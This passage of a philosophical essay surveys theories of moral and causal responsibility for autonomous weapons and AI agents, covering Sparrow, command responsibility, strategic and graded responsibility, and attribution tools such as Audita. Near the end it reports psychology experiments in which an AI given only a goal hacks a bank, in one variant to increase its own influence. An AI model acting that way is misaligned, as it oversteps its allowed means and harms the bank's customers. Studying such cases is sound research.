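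Sparrow argues that the commander is excused because a machine acting on its own reasons comes between the commander and the deaths. Neither case includes such a machine. The killer's machine picks at random, which Sparrow explicitly says is no sign of autonomy, and the mountain doesn't pick at all. Testing Sparrow's claim requires cases in which someone receives an order and decides how to carry it out.

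### Shells and child soldiers

Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible for stray artillery shells, but he finds this a peculiar model for "smart" weapons. Armies buy such weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably than shells do. If autonomy were only unpredictability, a more autonomous weapon would be less accurate. Sparrow infers that autonomy must instead be a capacity to choose the wrong target, though the weapon may seldom use it. He concedes that the sense in which a weapon "could" choose wrongly remains somewhat mysterious.

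This is an odd basis for excusing anyone. Suppose 5 in 100 artillery attacks hit people the army ought to spare, and 2 in 100 drone missions do. On Sparrow's view, an officer who orders an artillery attack is responsible for whom it hits, but if she sends the drone she may not be, even though the drone is less likely to hit the wrong people. A better reason to treat the weapons differently is that she can know more about where the shells will hit. They scatter around a point she chose, and she can find out how widely. A drone can make a mistake wherever something resembles a target, which may be thirty kilometres from any place she had in mind.

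An army can address this by testing the drone and restricting where it flies. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes military AI as the latest step in a long move towards killing from further away, which runs from artillery through strategic bombing to precision weapons. It argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in the technology. Wood argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) that an unsupervised weapon can extend the will of whoever deploys it rather than replace that will.

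Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is closer to his point, because children do choose. He stresses that they needn't be unreliable. Sending a child assassin may be more likely to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height. But the child might still do something else, and Sparrow thinks this possibility is enough to put the commander's responsibility in doubt.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply with two real cases in which children killed. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger, in Britain. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody was fully morally responsible for his death, assuming that the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. In central Africa, the Lord's Resistance Army abducted children, armed them and led them into massacres. Simpson and Müller see no ambiguity in this second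 case, and hold the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants responsible because adults had armed the children and sent them out.

Kony wanted unjust killings, so malice might explain the verdict here, as it did in Random Killing. Simpson and Müller reply with the case of a learner driver. Someone who lets a learner drive off alone is negligent, and he is responsible if she crashes, even if he meant well and she can almost drive. This is a good reply as long as handing over the task was negligent. But if the drone is more reliable than any soldier the commander could have sent, using it is not like letting a learner drive alone, and the commander's responsibility for its mistakes needs some other basis.

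### The soldier under command

Himmelreich prefers to compare the weapon to an adult soldier. Both form beliefs, make decisions and act on orders, and armies hold officers to account for what their soldiers do. He cites a US Army regulation that makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". A soldier really decides what to do, but he is also responsible for it. When a soldier shoots prisoners, the officer is responsible in addition to the soldier, so there is no gap in responsibility for the officer to fill.

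In law this difference is decisive, according to Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. International criminal law has a doctrine of superior responsibility, also known as command responsibility, under which commanders are liable for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. It has three elements:

- the commander and the perpetrator are superior and subordinate;
- the commander knew of the crimes or had reason to know of them;
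- the commander did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

Some lawyers want to use this doctrine to close the responsibility gap. Spadaro argues that it fails at the first element, because the relationship must be between persons. The International Criminal Court asks whether the commander had "effective control", meaning the material ability to prevent or punish crimes or to report them to the authorities. When it tried the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, it listed signs of such control, including the power to promote and discipline members of the force, but a commander cannot discipline a drone or hand it over to a prosecutor.

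Buchan and Tsagourias, two legal scholars whom Spadaro criticizes, think that a commander's control over an autonomous weapon is similar enough to control over a human subordinate. The commander can withdraw or replace the weapon, and can limit it to a certain area, period or type of target. Spadaro replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon, and nobody proposes to treat the others as subordinates.

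They also disagree about whether there has been a crime. The doctrine applies only if the subordinate committed one, and a crime normally requires a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias draw on the case of a soldier who has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. A court can't punish him, but what he did remains unlawful, and his superior may still be liable for failing to prevent it. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptions, whereas a machine can never have the required intent. Even with a human operator, there may be no crime. If the drone's mistake took the operator by surprise, the operator didn't commit one, so the operator's superior isn't liable.

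On this argument, the first unlawful strike may go unpunished, but it puts the operator and the commander on notice. If the commander lets her operators keep using the drone when she knows, or should know, that they will commit war crimes with it, she can be liable. She may have to ground it until someone reprograms it.

Spadaro's argument concerns only a legal doctrine on failures to act. It doesn't protect a commander who orders an unlawful attack, and it doesn't address moral answerability, which for Himmelreich requires only that the commander imposed a risk. But it does weaken Himmelreich's comparison with the human soldier. Officers are responsible for their soldiers partly because they can train, reason with and punish them, whereas a commander using a drone is closer to someone choosing equipment.

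Others object to contrasting soldiers with machines at all. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that errors in war will usually come from a series of linked mistakes by humans and machines, so the question is who is accountable for the whole system. Sparrow had already described such a case, in which a fighter pilot shoots at an aircraft because an AI system has marked it as hostile on his display. The pilot makes the decision himself, but he has no time to check the information it depends on.

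### Does the weapon decide anything?

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks the whole problem comes from the incoherent idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If the weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. It may also have rights, so switching it off or sending it to war could wrong it. If it isn't a moral agent, responsibility falls on the people who built and used it, to the extent that they should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other equipment failure, and the lack of a culprit is nothing to worry about.

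*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the journal article that Robillard summarizes, describes the weapon as a social institution in physical form. He believes that the weapon is not an agent, and that it makes no moral difference whether a decision procedure runs as software or is carried out by workers in an office building.

Children are the obvious difficulty for this division into tools and moral agents. A ten-year-old makes decisions without being fully responsible for them, and so falls in between. Sparrow anticipated the argument, remarking that people try to get rid of the middle ground by treating everything in it as one or the other, and that children show why this isn't always convincing. Every adult has passed through that middle ground, so Robillard can't just call it incoherent. He needs a reason why machines in particular can't be in it. His conclusion about the humans may still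 hold, since Kony is guilty whether or not his child soldiers count as moral agents.

A reader's comment below Robillard's post raises a more practical objection. Someone may be responsible in principle, but so many people stand between the machine's training and the shot that it is hard to work out who, or whether to hold them responsible individually or together. The same problem arises with Robillard's office building and with large companies.

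### How often may a weapon fail?

Simpson and Müller judge a weapon that is reliable but not perfect by its tolerance level, which they define as the degree of reliability that a system ought to have, given what it costs to make it safer, how bad its failures are and who suffers from them. A single failure doesn't always show whether a system meets this standard. For example, the malaria drug mefloquine makes some patients hallucinate. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug is good enough. Similarly, one bombed column of prisoners may not show whether a drone is reliable enough.

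Simpson and Müller add that somebody may be responsible for a harm even when nobody is to blame for it. For example, the company that sells Mefloquine knows that the drug harms some people and may owe them compensation, even though it does nothing wrong by selling it.

Simpson and Müller then have to say which failure rates are acceptable. One might think that none are, because the country with the drones spares its own soldiers and leaves the other side's civilians exposed. They discuss this by extending an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and four policies could reduce the total number of deaths.

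| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | No risk for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Fewer people die under policy F than under E, but F makes a million people five times less safe in order to protect the rest, which is hard to justify to the million. Under G some people gain more than others, but everyone is safer than before. H would be fairer still, but autonomous weapons can't provide it, since they remove the risk for one side's soldiers and leave some for the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller therefore compare the weapons to G. They require that civilians be at less risk than they would be from an all-human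 army, and that the risk be as low as is technically feasible.

The comparison with an all-human army assumes that the war would happen either way. Simpson and Müller admit that such weapons may make it too easy to go to war, but they treat this as a separate objection, even though it also affects civilians' risk of being killed. If drones halve a woman's risk of dying in a war but make the war three times as likely, her overall risk rises by half, and she is in the position of the unlucky million under F.

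A weapon's failure rate is also harder to measure than a drug's, because enemies try to make the weapon fail. Simpson and Müller themselves expect enemies to learn quickly which camouflage and tactics work against the weapons, so the rate found in testing may not last long in combat. Their least convincing prediction is that the horror of being killed by a robot will fade with familiarity, as shoppers' reluctance to use self-checkout terminals did.

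### Accepting the blame in advance

An acceptable failure rate will not satisfy anyone who agrees with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every death in war. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) agree with him in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They propose that someone of high rank, such as a president or a general, sign a contract accepting blame and punishment in advance for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The person needs no causal link to the deaths apart from the agreement, and would also receive the praise if the robots behaved well. They say the robots shouldn't be used if nobody is willing to sign.

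Champagne and Tonkens compare this to the captain of a ship, who takes the blame for the officers' actions as part of the job. They concede that it resembles scapegoating, but think informed consent makes it fair. They answer the cynic who expects a new volunteer after every massacre by saying that people learn from disasters, and that armies may otherwise use the robots with nobody responsible.

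The proposal would probably make presidents more careful, but it is less clear that a signature can make someone blameworthy. A person who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but the guarantor hasn't defaulted. A president could likewise agree to resign or even go to prison for what a drone did, and not deserve either. If deploying the drone was reckless, she is to blame whether or not she signed anything.

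The philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2022) rejects taking on blame like this. He argues that people can instead make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, either before or after the harm. This is easier to accept, because anyone can undertake to give an explanation. But one objection, which he later took up himself, is that announcing that one is responsible doesn't create responsibility where there was none.

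### Answering without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, meets that objection by arguing that the responsibility was there all along. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

1. they caused it or contributed to it;
2. they had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

Neither condition requires fault, so Kiener calls this "strict" answerability. His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A driver who dismissed the accident as nothing to do with him would add an insult to the parents' loss. They can ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and couldn't prevent it. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who should have taken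 the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologize. The driver can no longer keep the child safe, so answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do.

The driver can still avoid blame by showing that he took care, so this isn't strict liability. Most philosophers who write about answerability would still disagree. David Shoemaker, for instance, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment that the driver stands by or has reason to revise.

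Kiener's conditions give the expected verdicts in the earlier cases without relying on probabilistic outcomes. The rescue commander contributed to the ranger's death and had a duty to protect her team, and the drone's commander contributed to the prisoners' deaths and had a duty to guard against them, so both have to answer for those deaths. The shopkeeper who sold Ben his computer also contributed to what happened to Ben's mother, but he doesn't have to answer for the cancelled alarm because he had no duty to guard against it.

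When a machine causes harm, many people usually meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, programs a car to speed up when the road is clear, and its owner, Dan, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car accelerates and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that both Carol and Dan are answerable, and the testers, safety consultants and regulators may be too.

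Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) starts from the same division of decisions among machine, developers and operators, and concludes that no single actor can definitively be held responsible. Kiener, by contrast, concludes that there is too much responsibility. He thinks this creates a dilemma, because nobody can demand answers from everyone responsible, and picking a few would be arbitrary and unjust. His earlier idea of taking responsibility helps, since a person who does so gives others permission to hold them answerable.

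Kiener is less persuasive about blame. Some critics say that a gap in blame remains. He replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear what blame would add unless their answers reveal a fault. That seems right for the lorry driver. In Sparrow's case, a human pilot would have faced a war crimes trial for the bombing, whereas the relatives of the dead soldiers would hear from engineers and officers who had all taken due care. Sparrow and Kiener disagree about whether the relatives are entitled to more.

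## A launch decided by several people: when no single order makes the difference

Himmelreich assumes that no two commanders have authority over the same thing, but governments deliberately give several people authority over the most dangerous weapons. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) analyses the two-person rule for the Minuteman II, an American nuclear missile. The President first decides whether to authorize a launch. Two officers at the launch site must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that nobody can turn both.

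Suppose all three go ahead and the missiles destroy half the world. Naumov and Tao hold a participant responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. They call this counterfactual responsibility. "Strategic responsibility" is a clearer label, because the but-for test is also counterfactual. The table shows who could have guaranteed the opposite result for each possible ending.

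| How the process ends | President | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The President doesn't authorize a launch | No | No | No |
| The President authorizes it, but at least one officer doesn't turn the key | No | No | No |
| Both officers turn their keys and the missiles launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three are responsible for the launch, since any of them could have stopped it. The other two rows matter if an enemy has already attacked and the country is relying on a counterstrike. A President who doesn't authorize the counterstrike isn't responsible for its absence, because an officer might have refused anyway. Officer A isn't responsible either if he is the only one who refuses, because he couldn't guarantee that Officer B would turn her key.

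That is hard to accept. Officer B did turn her key, so the missiles would have launched if Officer A had turned his, and his refusal passes the but-for test. The but-for test holds the other people's choices fixed, whereas a strategy has to work against every choice they might have made. Naumov and Tao mention another kind of responsibility, for "seeing to it" that something happens. It covers the President, whose refusal guaranteed that there would be no strike, and it would cover Officer A as well.

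The President's order to launch gets a mixed result on the four questions. The launch would not have happened without it. But the order would have failed in any similar situation in which an officer refused, so the President lacks robust tracking control over the launch. The President knew exactly what the order was for, and two other people also had to act. Still, nobody would excuse a President on the grounds that the officers might have disobeyed.

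### Gap-free mechanisms

Naumov and Tao use "responsibility gap" in a different sense from Matthias and Sparrow, who worry that a machine can't bear responsibility. In Naumov and Tao's sense, a gap can exist even if every participant is a competent adult, because no single person could have prevented the outcome. They call a decision-making mechanism gap-free if at least one participant is responsible wherever the process ends. The missile rule is not gap-free, because no one is responsible at two of its three end points.

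They prove that, when everyone knows the earlier moves, a mechanism is gap-free exactly if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path through it contains a point at which one participant can guarantee either result. Their example is a dean who can approve or reject a proposal, or pass it to a committee of three. No committee member controls the majority vote, so none of them is responsible for the decision. The dean is responsible because the dean could have decided the other way instead of delegating.

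Users of autonomous machines are often in the dean's position. Ben could have cancelled his mother's alarm himself, or kept it by never giving the agent the instruction. On this definition he is responsible for the cancellation, however little he could predict it. For cases with hidden information, Naumov and Tao add that a person is responsible only if they knew how to avoid the result. If Alice holds out a long straw and a short one and Bob picks the short one, he isn't responsible, because he didn't know which was which. This condition does little to excuse Ben, who knew how to go through his own bills, although he had no particular reason to think he should.

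The definition doesn't require a participant to be a moral agent, so software that turned the second key would count as responsible on the same terms as the officer. A companion paper, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), suggests in a footnote that responsibility for artificial agents should for now probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. That may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

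### The car that braked at a yellow light

The companion paper begins with an accident involving Naumov's uncle, who had just bought his first car. He was approaching a junction when the light turned yellow. He braked, and a lorry hit him from behind, broke his neck and pushed his car through the junction. He recovered. In the paper's model, each driver can brake or continue. If the uncle brakes, the vehicles collide whatever the lorry driver does, and if the uncle continues, they don't. Only the uncle had a strategy that would have prevented the collision, so he alone is responsible. Jiang and Naumov add that the uncle, a nuclear physicist, must have known how hard it is to stop a lorry.

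As a judgment about blame, this is unacceptable. Part of the trouble is that the model begins when the light changes, which leaves out the lorry driver's earlier choice of whether to keep a safe distance. Once the model includes that choice, he had a strategy too, because keeping his distance would have let him stop in time. But the uncle remains responsible even then, because the model contains no duty to stop at a yellow light when it is safe, or to leave the driver ahead room to do so. The result is more tolerable if "responsible" means only answerable, since the uncle would have a good answer if someone asked why he braked.

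Jiang and Naumov also worry about what they call diffusion, where several people are responsible for the same outcome. If fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, each factory can blame the other. The missile launch has the same problem, with three people involved.

Their hardest case is clemency for prisoners on death row. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have guaranteed his survival, so on the strategic definition nobody is responsible, even if one decides before the other. The but-for test fails too, because he would still have died if only one of them had supported him.

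### Frankfurt's objection

Both papers base their definition on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. People rely on this principle when they say "I had no choice", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) points out. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated it in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969) in order to reject it, although both papers credit it to him.

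His counterexample, which *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* retells, involves two men, Black and Jones. Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits to see what Jones will decide, and will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

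A similar example raises a problem in the missile case. Suppose someone has secretly rigged Officer A's console so that his key turns by itself if he hesitates, but he turns it without hesitating. Because of the device, he had no strategy that would have prevented the launch, so the strategic definition clears him even though the device never operated.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a reply from defenders of the principle, known as the "flicker of freedom". The device has to detect some sign that the officer is wavering, and whether he gives that sign is still up to him, so he could have done something differently. This may save the principle but not the strategic definition, since a moment's hesitation wouldn't have stopped the missiles.

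### Actual causes

The but-for test fails in both the clemency case and the rigged key case, but for different reasons. The two refusals overdetermine the execution, because each was enough to bring it about. The rigged key is a case of preemption, in which a backup would have produced the result if the actual cause had not. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates preemption with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw clearly broke the bottle, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

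Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl handle such cases with structural causal models, which describe a situation by variables and equations. For a forest fire, let L be 1 if lightning strikes, M be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and F be 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start the fire, then

F = max(L, M).

If the wood is so wet that it takes both lightning and a match to start a fire, F = min(L, M). To work out what would have happened without the match, one sets M to 0, ignores whatever made the arsonist drop the match, and recalculates F.

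In plain terms, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. both of them happened;
2. one can change some of the other circumstances, if necessary, so that the outcome occurs with the event and not without it;
3. under those changes, the event still produces the outcome even if one resets any of the steps between them to what actually happened;
4. the proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

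The match is a cause of the fire because, without the lightning, the fire would depend on the match. The lightning is a cause for the same reason, and so is each refusal of clemency.

The third step rules out Billy's throw as a cause. His throw passes the second step because, if Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have broken only if he threw. But his rock never actually hit the bottle. If one puts that fact back into the case where only he throws, the bottle stays whole. Suzy's throw passes the third step because her rock did hit.

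This works only if the model has variables for the rocks hitting the bottle. In a simpler model, with variables only for who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws are causes. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the events better. But it also gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses the variables. As he notes, smoking can't be a cause of lung cancer in a model that has no variable for smoking. If the developer's lawyers drew up a model of Ben's case, it might have no variable for the decision to let the agent cancel contracts without asking.

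### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Causation is all or nothing, but responsibility seems to come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of an actual cause as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things one has to change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5 instead, each of the six votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1.

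For the missile launch, the President and both officers each have a degree of responsibility of 1. If the President gives the order and only Officer A refuses, A's refusal has degree 1 for the absence of a strike, and if both officers refuse, each refusal has degree 1/2. Under the strategic definition, nobody is responsible in either case.

These degrees measure how close someone came to being decisive, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The degrees aren't shares of a whole, since those of the six winning voters add up to 6. A person who casts the only vote in an election has degree 1, and so does each supporter of a candidate who wins 100–99, though those supporters might reasonably feel less responsible. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) nevertheless reports that the measure qualitatively matches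 how people allocate responsibility.

The size of a person's contribution doesn't affect their degree of responsibility either. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, and it collapses. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and propose weights to make the heavier load count for more. But the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so by their formula both people have degree 1, with or without the weights.

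Their degree of blame takes account of what a person knew. It is the degree of responsibility one would expect the act to have, given the person's beliefs beforehand. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle, nobody knows which, has a live round. The marksman with the live round has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. Before firing, each thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the live round was his, so each has a degree of blame of

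1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

This is close to Himmelreich's view of the commander, because it depends on the risk taken, not the result. A marksman who was wrongly certain that his rifle held a blank would not be to blame, even if he killed the prisoner.

### Ben, the developer and the agent

Ben's case needs only a small model. Let U be 1 if Ben tells the agent to cut his bills, S be 1 if the agent selects the alarm contract, and D be 1 if the developer lets it cancel contracts without asking. Given the unhelpful label on the bank statement, S = U. The alarm contract ends if S and D are both 1:

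C = min(S, D).

Ben's instruction, the agent's selection and the developer's decision all have degree 1, because setting any one of them to 0 saves the alarm. The formula identifies all three as causes but doesn't rank them.

Suppose Ben's sister gave her own copy of the agent the same instruction, and both cancellations, either of which would have been enough on its own, reached the alarm company in the same overnight batch.

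| | Ben's instruction | His agent's selection | The developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben acts alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| His sister does the same | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The developer keeps degree 1 because its decision affected both copies. Ben did exactly what he did before, but his degree halves just because his sister was equally careless. His mother seems to have little reason to hold him less responsible.

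The degree of blame also depends on probabilities. If Ben thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the agent would cancel something like the alarm, his degree of blame is 0.02. If the developer had seen this happen in 5 per cent of its tests, its degree is 0.05. If the agent's model of the world gave a 90 per cent chance that the contract was for an alarm, the agent's degree is 0.9. The formula can assign blame even to an agent that can't be responsible for anything.

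### Beckers and sufficient sets

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, deliberately proposes a definition that applies to machines as well as people. An agent is responsible for an outcome under three conditions:

- the agent had control over the action;
- the action caused the outcome;
- the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently.

Beckers counts anything a machine does by running its program correctly as under the machine's control. This standard is much weaker than the one used in the debate about weapons. Sparrow's aircraft would meet Beckers's standard when it bombed the surrendering soldiers.

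Beckers rejects a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation. Under this version, one may hold other circumstances at their actual values but not change them. In one of his objections, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Each shot would have been enough to kill. The death depends on the leader's decision alone, so the later version counts him as a cause but not the people who obeyed him. In another example, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C, who was going to shoot only if B didn't, kills the prisoner. The later version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, although nobody fired that gun.

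Beckers prefers to build on the legal scholar Richard Wright's definition of a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. Such a set consists of actual conditions that together guarantee the outcome, but would not do so without that element. By this definition, each gang member's shot is a cause, but loading the gun isn't, because it could have contributed to the death only together with a shot that B never fired.

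Wright's test needs a correction. Suppose the first of two assassins holds his fire and the second kills the victim. On Wright's test, the first assassin's restraint helped to cause the death, because it left the victim standing in the path of the second bullet. Beckers therefore adds that the alternative action must not lead to the outcome along the same route or part of it. If the first assassin had fired, he would have killed the victim by a shorter version of that route, so his restraint isn't a cause.

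An agent meets the third condition if, by its own estimate, its action made the outcome more likely than some alternative would have. It also meets the condition if the outcome was equally likely either way but the action made the agent more likely to be the one who caused it. The second case covers a firing squad member who is certain the others will shoot anyway, and it should also cover a user who says somebody else would have given the machine the same instruction.

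By Beckers's standard, Ben is responsible to a small degree because he thought his instruction raised the chance of losing the alarm from roughly zero to 2 per cent. If he had never thought of the danger, he wouldn't be responsible at all. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame needn't excuse him in that case, because it can also be calculated from the beliefs a person ought to have had, though the formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure has a degree of blame of 0 given his own beliefs, but a high one given what he would have learned from the literature and a blood pressure test.

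### Dividing responsibility between machines

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility into shares. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. Braking fails to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The cars crash unless at least one stops. Neither brakes, so they crash.

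If both had braked, the probability of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so Mu and Najib divide up only the remaining 0.88. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the participants one at a time and averages over every order of adding them. If only the first car fails to brake, the probability of a crash is 0.6, and if only the second fails to brake, it is 0.2. The shares are

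first car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The first car gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. If both cars brake and crash anyway, neither bears any responsibility. That seems right if snow is the only problem, but if the second car stops badly because its owner never replaced the worn tyres, the owner's neglect reduces the second car's share. Mu and Najib prove several properties of the method, including that equal contributions get equal shares, but they report no experiments and don't present it as a theory of moral responsibility.

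*Audita*, by contrast, tests its method on simulated accidents and on working teams of language models. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, start from a signed record in which every message between machines names its author and the earlier messages it responds to. Their software then examines each possible cause in three stages:

1. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as Billy's throw.
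2. It grades the rest, using the later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition and Chockler and Halpern's degrees.
3. It reruns the events without each supposed cause and keeps only those whose removal makes the outcome sufficiently less likely.

Finally, it checks whether each participant broke a duty registered in advance. It finds a participant culpable only if they both broke a duty and were a cause.

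In one test, Du and Chen introduced faults into the work of teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, then measured how far each method's answers were from the correct degrees of responsibility. Audita's average error was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for a method based on Shapley values and 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In 95 to 98 per cent of the failures, the model that had made the mistake shared responsibility with the one that was supposed to combine the answers and catch the mistake. In a second test, with simulated robot accidents based on the patterns in 42 public accident records, Audita made no errors. It also named no culprit in 300 accidents that had none, whereas the language models always named one, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none".

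These scores show that Audita applies its own theory accurately, since the correct answers come from the same account of causation and duty. On a set of existing logs that nobody could rerun, it identified the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, below the language models' 41.3 to 51.1 per cent. Audita can analyse only what is recorded. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the machines' coordination outside the record, it missed 15.7 per cent of the responsibility. Computing time doubles with each additional candidate, so Audita can analyse only roughly eight candidates in about a second. None of the tests used physical robots.

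### Whose duties, and who pays?

Audita's results depend heavily on the duties. Without them, its error in the mathematics test rose to 0.408. Du and Chen also let a malicious agent arrange 600 accidents so that an innocent agent became a genuine cause, for example by doing harm only if the innocent agent had sent a message. This worked every time, and the innocent agent escaped a finding of culpability only because it had broken no duty. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts fixed, the findings of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. Whoever writes the list of duties therefore decides many of the findings before anything has gone wrong, and a developer who wrote it would have an interest in giving Ben the duty to check contracts.

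Even an agreed list of duties does not settle whether someone had a good enough reason to act. Chockler and Halpern give the example of Truman, who was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki under any reasonable model. Whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what would have happened as a result. Their definitions deliberately leave out both considerations.

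A degree of responsibility also doesn't determine who should pay. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle worth 100 dollars at the same moment, each of them has a degree of 1/2, and it seems fair for each to pay 50 dollars. But if Billy has no money, a standard rule of American tort law lets the owner recover the full 100 dollars from Suzy. Suzy has to cover Billy's share so that the owner, who didn't break the bottle, doesn't bear the loss.

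## Instructions that name only a goal: experiments with bank hacking and die rolls

Chockler and Halpern's formula gives Ben, his software agent and its developer the same degree of responsibility for the cancelled alarm. Most people would probably hold some of them more responsible than others. Psychologists have started to measure how people make these judgments, using stories in which a user tells a machine what to achieve and the machine chooses a harmful method.

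### Henry Brown and the bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments based on one story. Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention banks or suggest anything illegal. The AI considers several options, decides that hacking would work best, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank. The bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

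Participants rated Henry and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the result. In a version of the but-for test, they also estimated how likely the hack would have been without Henry's contribution and without the AI's. A low estimate means that the contribution seemed necessary.

In the first experiment, 50 participants rated the AI 80.4 for causality and Henry 42.2. They also rated the AI higher for blame (78.4 against 45) and for ability to foresee the result (67.9 against 38.1). The but-for ratings were 16.1 for the AI and 38.3 for Henry. Henry's but-for rating is odd, because in the story his request set off the hack. Perhaps participants thought that an AI willing to rob a bank for Henry would eventually have done so for one of its millions of other users.

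The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

- Henry sets the goal and the means. He tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at Zonda National Bank.
- Henry sets only the goal, as before.
- The AI sets both. Henry merely mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence in society, and hacks the bank to get some.

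| Henry / the AI | Henry sets goal and means | Henry sets only the goal | The AI sets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | 82.0 / 62.2 | 50.9 / 79.5 | 48.0 / 78.1 |
| Blame | 86.7 / 47.4 | 49.7 / 73.7 | 49.4 / 73.2 |
| Foreseeability | 81.0 / 51.9 | 42.3 / 68.9 | 41.3 / 69.3 |
| Likelihood of the hack without them | 24.0 / 21.8 | 41.0 / 19.0 | 48.3 / 29.1 |

When Henry specified the hacking, participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI, even though the AI carried out the theft. This is unusual, because people tend to give more weight to the cause closer to the result.

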